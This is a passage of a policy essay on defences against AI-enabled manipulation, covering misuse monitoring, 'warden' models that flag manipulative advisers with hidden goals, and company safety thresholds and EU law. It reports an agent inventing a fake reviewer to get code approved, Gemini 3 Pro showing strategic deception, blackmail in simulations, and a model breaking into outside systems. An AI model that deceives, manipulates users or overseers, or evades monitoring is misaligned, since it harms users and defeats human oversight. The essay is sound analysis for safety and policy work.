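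A fraudster may not need to remove a model's safeguards. OpenAI's February 2026 report on misuse describes a scam network that approached American men in their 40s who worked in medicine, often by replying to their posts about golf. A model has no reason to refuse to write a friendly message about golf. The pattern becomes suspicious only across many messages, so OpenAI has to look for it in the activity of whole accounts. This monitoring can stop a campaign that refusals don't, but usually after it has reached some victims.

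Monitoring could also catch an agent that starts contacting strangers on its own initiative, provided that somebody is watching while it runs.

### A second model that warns the user

Another approach is to give the user a model of their own. Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Wardens*, asked 120 people to make four decisions with an AI adviser: whom to hire, which fund to invest in, which strategy to present to a board, and how much access to give a coding agent. The adviser was honest in two of the decisions, and in the other two it had a hidden goal, such as selling a high-fee fund or getting access to all the user's personal files.

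Some participants also had a "warden", a second model that read the conversation and could send them private warnings. It couldn't see the adviser's reasoning or block the adviser's messages. Participants made the decision that manipulative advisers were steering them towards 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one, even though the warden was an older and weaker model than the adviser. The reduction was 45 percentage points for investment and about 38 for file access and the board presentation. In hiring it was only 19 points and could be due to chance.

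The researchers also ran 16,212 simulated conversations in which a model took the user's place. A warden no more capable than the simulated user cut the manipulator's success rate from 34.7% to 13.5%, and one as capable as the manipulator cut it to 10.8%. This suggests that people could protect themselves against advanced models with cheaper ones, though the simulated users were often poor predictors of what real people would do.

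The main drawback is false alarms. Users with honest advisers made the right decision 8.6 percentage points less often when a warden was present. In hiring, for example, the warden sometimes flagged an ordinary discussion of two candidates' strengths as an attempt to steer the user. Most conversations are presumably honest, so even a small effect can change many decisions. The table applies the experiment's rates to 1,000 conversations.

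| Share of advisers that are manipulative | Bad decisions prevented | Good decisions lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.5 | 85 |
| 10% | 35 | 77 |
| 20% | 70 | 69 |
| 50% | 175 | 43 |

At these rates, a warden does more good than harm only if at least about one adviser in five is manipulative, or if the bad decisions do much more harm than the good ones do good. The second condition is easily met when someone is about to send their savings to a new friend. Losing some of the good decisions also did little damage, since people who refused an honest coding agent access to a whole folder usually offered it the files it needed. A warden therefore makes most sense for large payments and other risky decisions, and much less sense for constant use.

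A warden can help against both a human manipulator and a model pursuing an unapproved aim, because it can work without identifying who chose the hidden goal. But a scam victim would have to install it, let it read their private messages and trust it over someone they have considered a friend for six weeks. Wachowiak and colleagues used an off-the-shelf model as the manipulator, and a model trained to get past wardens might succeed more often. A company that slanted its assistant could also slant the warden if it supplied both.

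### Labels and routine checks

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to ensure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious. Romance scammers would not label their chatbots, because an honest label would ruin the scam. Labels also do little about open persuasion, since people who know they are talking to an AI still change their minds, and may even argue back less. A label would not help users of a slanted assistant either, because they already know it is an AI and would need to know whose interests it serves.

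Routine checks don't require anyone to notice manipulation. A bank can call a customer back on the number it already has. A software project can ignore approvals from new accounts, a rule that would have excluded the approval from the reviewer the agent invented in July 2026. That attack failed because people examined the code regardless of the friendly messages about it.

Such checks protect against both people and models. If two reviewers each miss one attack in ten, and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only one in a hundred. But their mistakes may not be independent if they ask the same AI assistant for its opinion. Checking also takes time, which many volunteer maintainers don't have, and a model can submit far more requests than they can read. Some things can't be checked at all, because no procedure can verify an opinion about immigration or the sincerity of a companion.

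### Google DeepMind's threshold

Companies can also decide in advance how manipulative a model must be before they strengthen its safeguards. Flynn, King and Dragan announced such a threshold for Google DeepMind in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025). Under the April 2026 revision of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in identified high-stakes settings, and if this could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm beyond what people could cause without generative AI. Google calls the threshold exploratory and expects it may change a great deal.

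Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes how the company tests its models for manipulation. A trial with 610 people in the UK compared information cards with models told to manipulate people, as in the policy experiments by Akbulut and colleagues. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro both had more effect than the cards on most measures. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics more often than its predecessor, even in simulated conversations where it was not told to persuade. But the two models did not differ significantly in how well they persuaded people, and Google concluded that Gemini 3 Pro was not near the level that would trigger an alert.

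Kowal and colleagues point out that the trial was too small to be very reassuring. On average, the odds that a participant changed sides were more than twice as high with the newer model as with the older one. A difference that large can still fail to reach statistical significance. In an invented example with 60 people in each group, doubling the odds would raise the switching rate from 30% to 46%, but the 95% confidence interval for that increase would run from about −1 to 33 percentage points. The newer model could then be no more persuasive than the older one or much more persuasive, though the best guess would still be that it was more persuasive.

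If a model came near the threshold, Google would assess how close it was and draw up a response. If the model crossed it, Google would have to develop safeguards, test them and prepare a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal body would review this before any public release. Google also recommends stronger security for such a model, to keep insiders and well-resourced criminals from stealing its parameters and removing the safeguards.

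These steps leave Google considerable discretion. When it decides whether a release is acceptable, it may consider that a rival's model has similar abilities and weaker safeguards, since its own release would then add little risk. If every company reasoned this way, the least careful one would set the standard for all. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an assessment by a member of the research organisation GovAI, welcomes the April revision but criticises its thin section on governance. Google doesn't explain who can block a release or what happens when its teams disagree, and it makes no firm commitment about when outsiders will take part.

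The manipulation threshold covers only misuse by people. A separate part of Google's framework covers models that might escape human control, based on their ability to act stealthily and understand their own situation. Outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro had a substantial tendency towards strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. Google judged severe harm very unlikely because the model was bad at stealth, solving only one of four challenges. This reasoning would not apply to a more capable model with the same tendency.

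### OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI

OpenAI's original Preparedness Framework, its policy on the most serious risks, tracked persuasion as one of four categories and graded it from "low" to "critical". In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised a sharper focus on the risks that matter most, and the new version no longer included persuasion.

*OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's reasons for leaving persuasion out of the framework. The company argued that the framework was only for risks that met a specific definition of severe harm, and that persuasion didn't meet it. It also argued that many of the problems needed solutions across society, and pointed to its work on C2PA, a technical standard for recording where a piece of media came from, and its support for state laws on the subject.

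The blogger found this argument entirely unconvincing. Fortune (2025) quotes Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, who thought OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected that the same update also ended the requirement to test retrained versions of models. This change is relevant to persuasion because retraining removed GPT-4o's refusals.

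OpenAI has a reasonable case for relying on monitoring rather than pre-release tests to counter influence operations. Monitoring can reveal what a propagandist is doing, whereas a test can't show whether the propagandist will find an audience. The case is weaker for a model that could manipulate OpenAI's own staff before release, and for the open-weight models OpenAI has published, which it can't monitor.

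Harmful manipulation has since reappeared in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to comply with Californian and European rules. OpenAI sets three levels of capability for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and still prefers monitoring after release. The only figures it gives for severe harm are more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage or losses from a single incident. Thousands of separate frauds could together cost their victims more than $1 billion, even if each one fell far below that threshold.

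The same document partly covers a model that manipulates people for its own ends. OpenAI's definition of loss of control includes a model acting autonomously in ways that would count as extortion or theft if a human did them. This seems to cover the blackmail in Anthropic's simulations. OpenAI was preparing another version of its main Preparedness Framework in August 2026, after an unreleased model got into outside systems during a test, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

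Anthropic makes a similar division. As of July 2026, the thresholds in its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy covered chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and automated research, but not manipulation. Its separate compliance framework does cover it. Manipulation is therefore mainly a matter of legal compliance for OpenAI and Anthropic, whereas Google includes it in its own safety policy. Elon Musk's company xAI also assessed its Grok model for manipulation (*Grok 4.20 System Card*, 2026).

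### European law

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans certain uses of AI outright, and two of its bans cover manipulation. The first covers subliminal techniques and "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". It applies only if their aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. People must also make a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The second ban, which has the same condition about harm, covers exploiting people's age, disability, or social or economic situation.

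A romance scam that takes someone's savings would easily meet these conditions, but it was already illegal, and a gang outside Europe is unlikely to fear an extra charge. The conditions are harder to apply to a slanted assistant that shifts a million users' opinions very slightly, because perhaps no single user has suffered significant harm, and nobody can identify those who would otherwise have voted differently. Since an effect can be enough, a company can't necessarily defend itself by showing that it meant no harm, which could matter if its chatbot learned to flatter people without anyone planning it.

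A company that breaks these bans can face a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The American states suing OpenAI don't have to prove manipulation in this sense, because they mainly accuse the company of misdescribing its product.

The second route applies to the companies that build the most advanced models. The Act requires them to manage systemic risks, and the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice sets out one way to do so (artificialintelligenceact.eu). Companies that follow the Code must assess four main risks: harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. METR (2025) uses the same four in its example of a safety framework.

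The Code doesn't require proof that a particular person was harmed, so it can apply before a model's release, when Article 5 is hard to apply. The Code has probably helped to bring manipulation back into OpenAI's documents. But companies still choose most of their own tests, and an assessment can contain very little, as OpenAI's framework shows.

Outsiders could check some of this. In the eight-week experiment on stealth persuasion, the slanted assistant mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations. An auditor who held 200 similar conversations would have a 99.9% chance of seeing at least one mention. But the auditor would have to compare many answers with those of a neutral assistant to recognise the slant, and could still miss it if the owner slanted only the answers given to certain users.

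### Objections to restricting persuasion

The ability to change minds is often useful. Kowal and colleagues cite studies in which models weakened belief in conspiracy theories, made people more willing to get vaccinated and increased concern about climate change. Making a model less persuasive in general would also make it worse at talking someone out of a dangerous false belief.

Refusals can also be too broad, because legitimate requests can look much like a recruiter's. A novelist may want a convincing speech for a villain, and a teacher may want an example of propaganda for pupils to analyse.

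Restricting political persuasion is harder because someone has to decide which arguments are acceptable. One of the statements FAR.AI classes as controversial is that vaccines should be a personal choice. Many people consider this view harmful, but it is legal to hold and argue for. A model that refused to defend it but readily defended compulsory vaccination would influence the debate. If the model were a popular assistant, this could affect more people than most propaganda does. FAR.AI scores controversial topics separately from clearly harmful ones, and a higher refusal rate on the controversial topics isn't necessarily an improvement.

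Governments face legal limits too, especially in the United States. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against falsely claiming military honours and rejected the idea that free speech never protects lies. Fraud remains punishable, so a law against lying to people to take their money would be much easier to defend than one against AI-written political arguments, even false ones.

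Rules about conduct avoid some of these difficulties. A ban on impersonation, or a duty to disclose who is paying for an assistant's advice, applies equally to every political view. A company could also instruct its assistant to use only accurate claims. This instruction made GPT-4o much worse at spreading conspiracy theories but hardly any worse at correcting them. The assistant could still mislead people by leaving out inconvenient facts, and a rule to prevent that would require someone to decide which facts every argument has to include.
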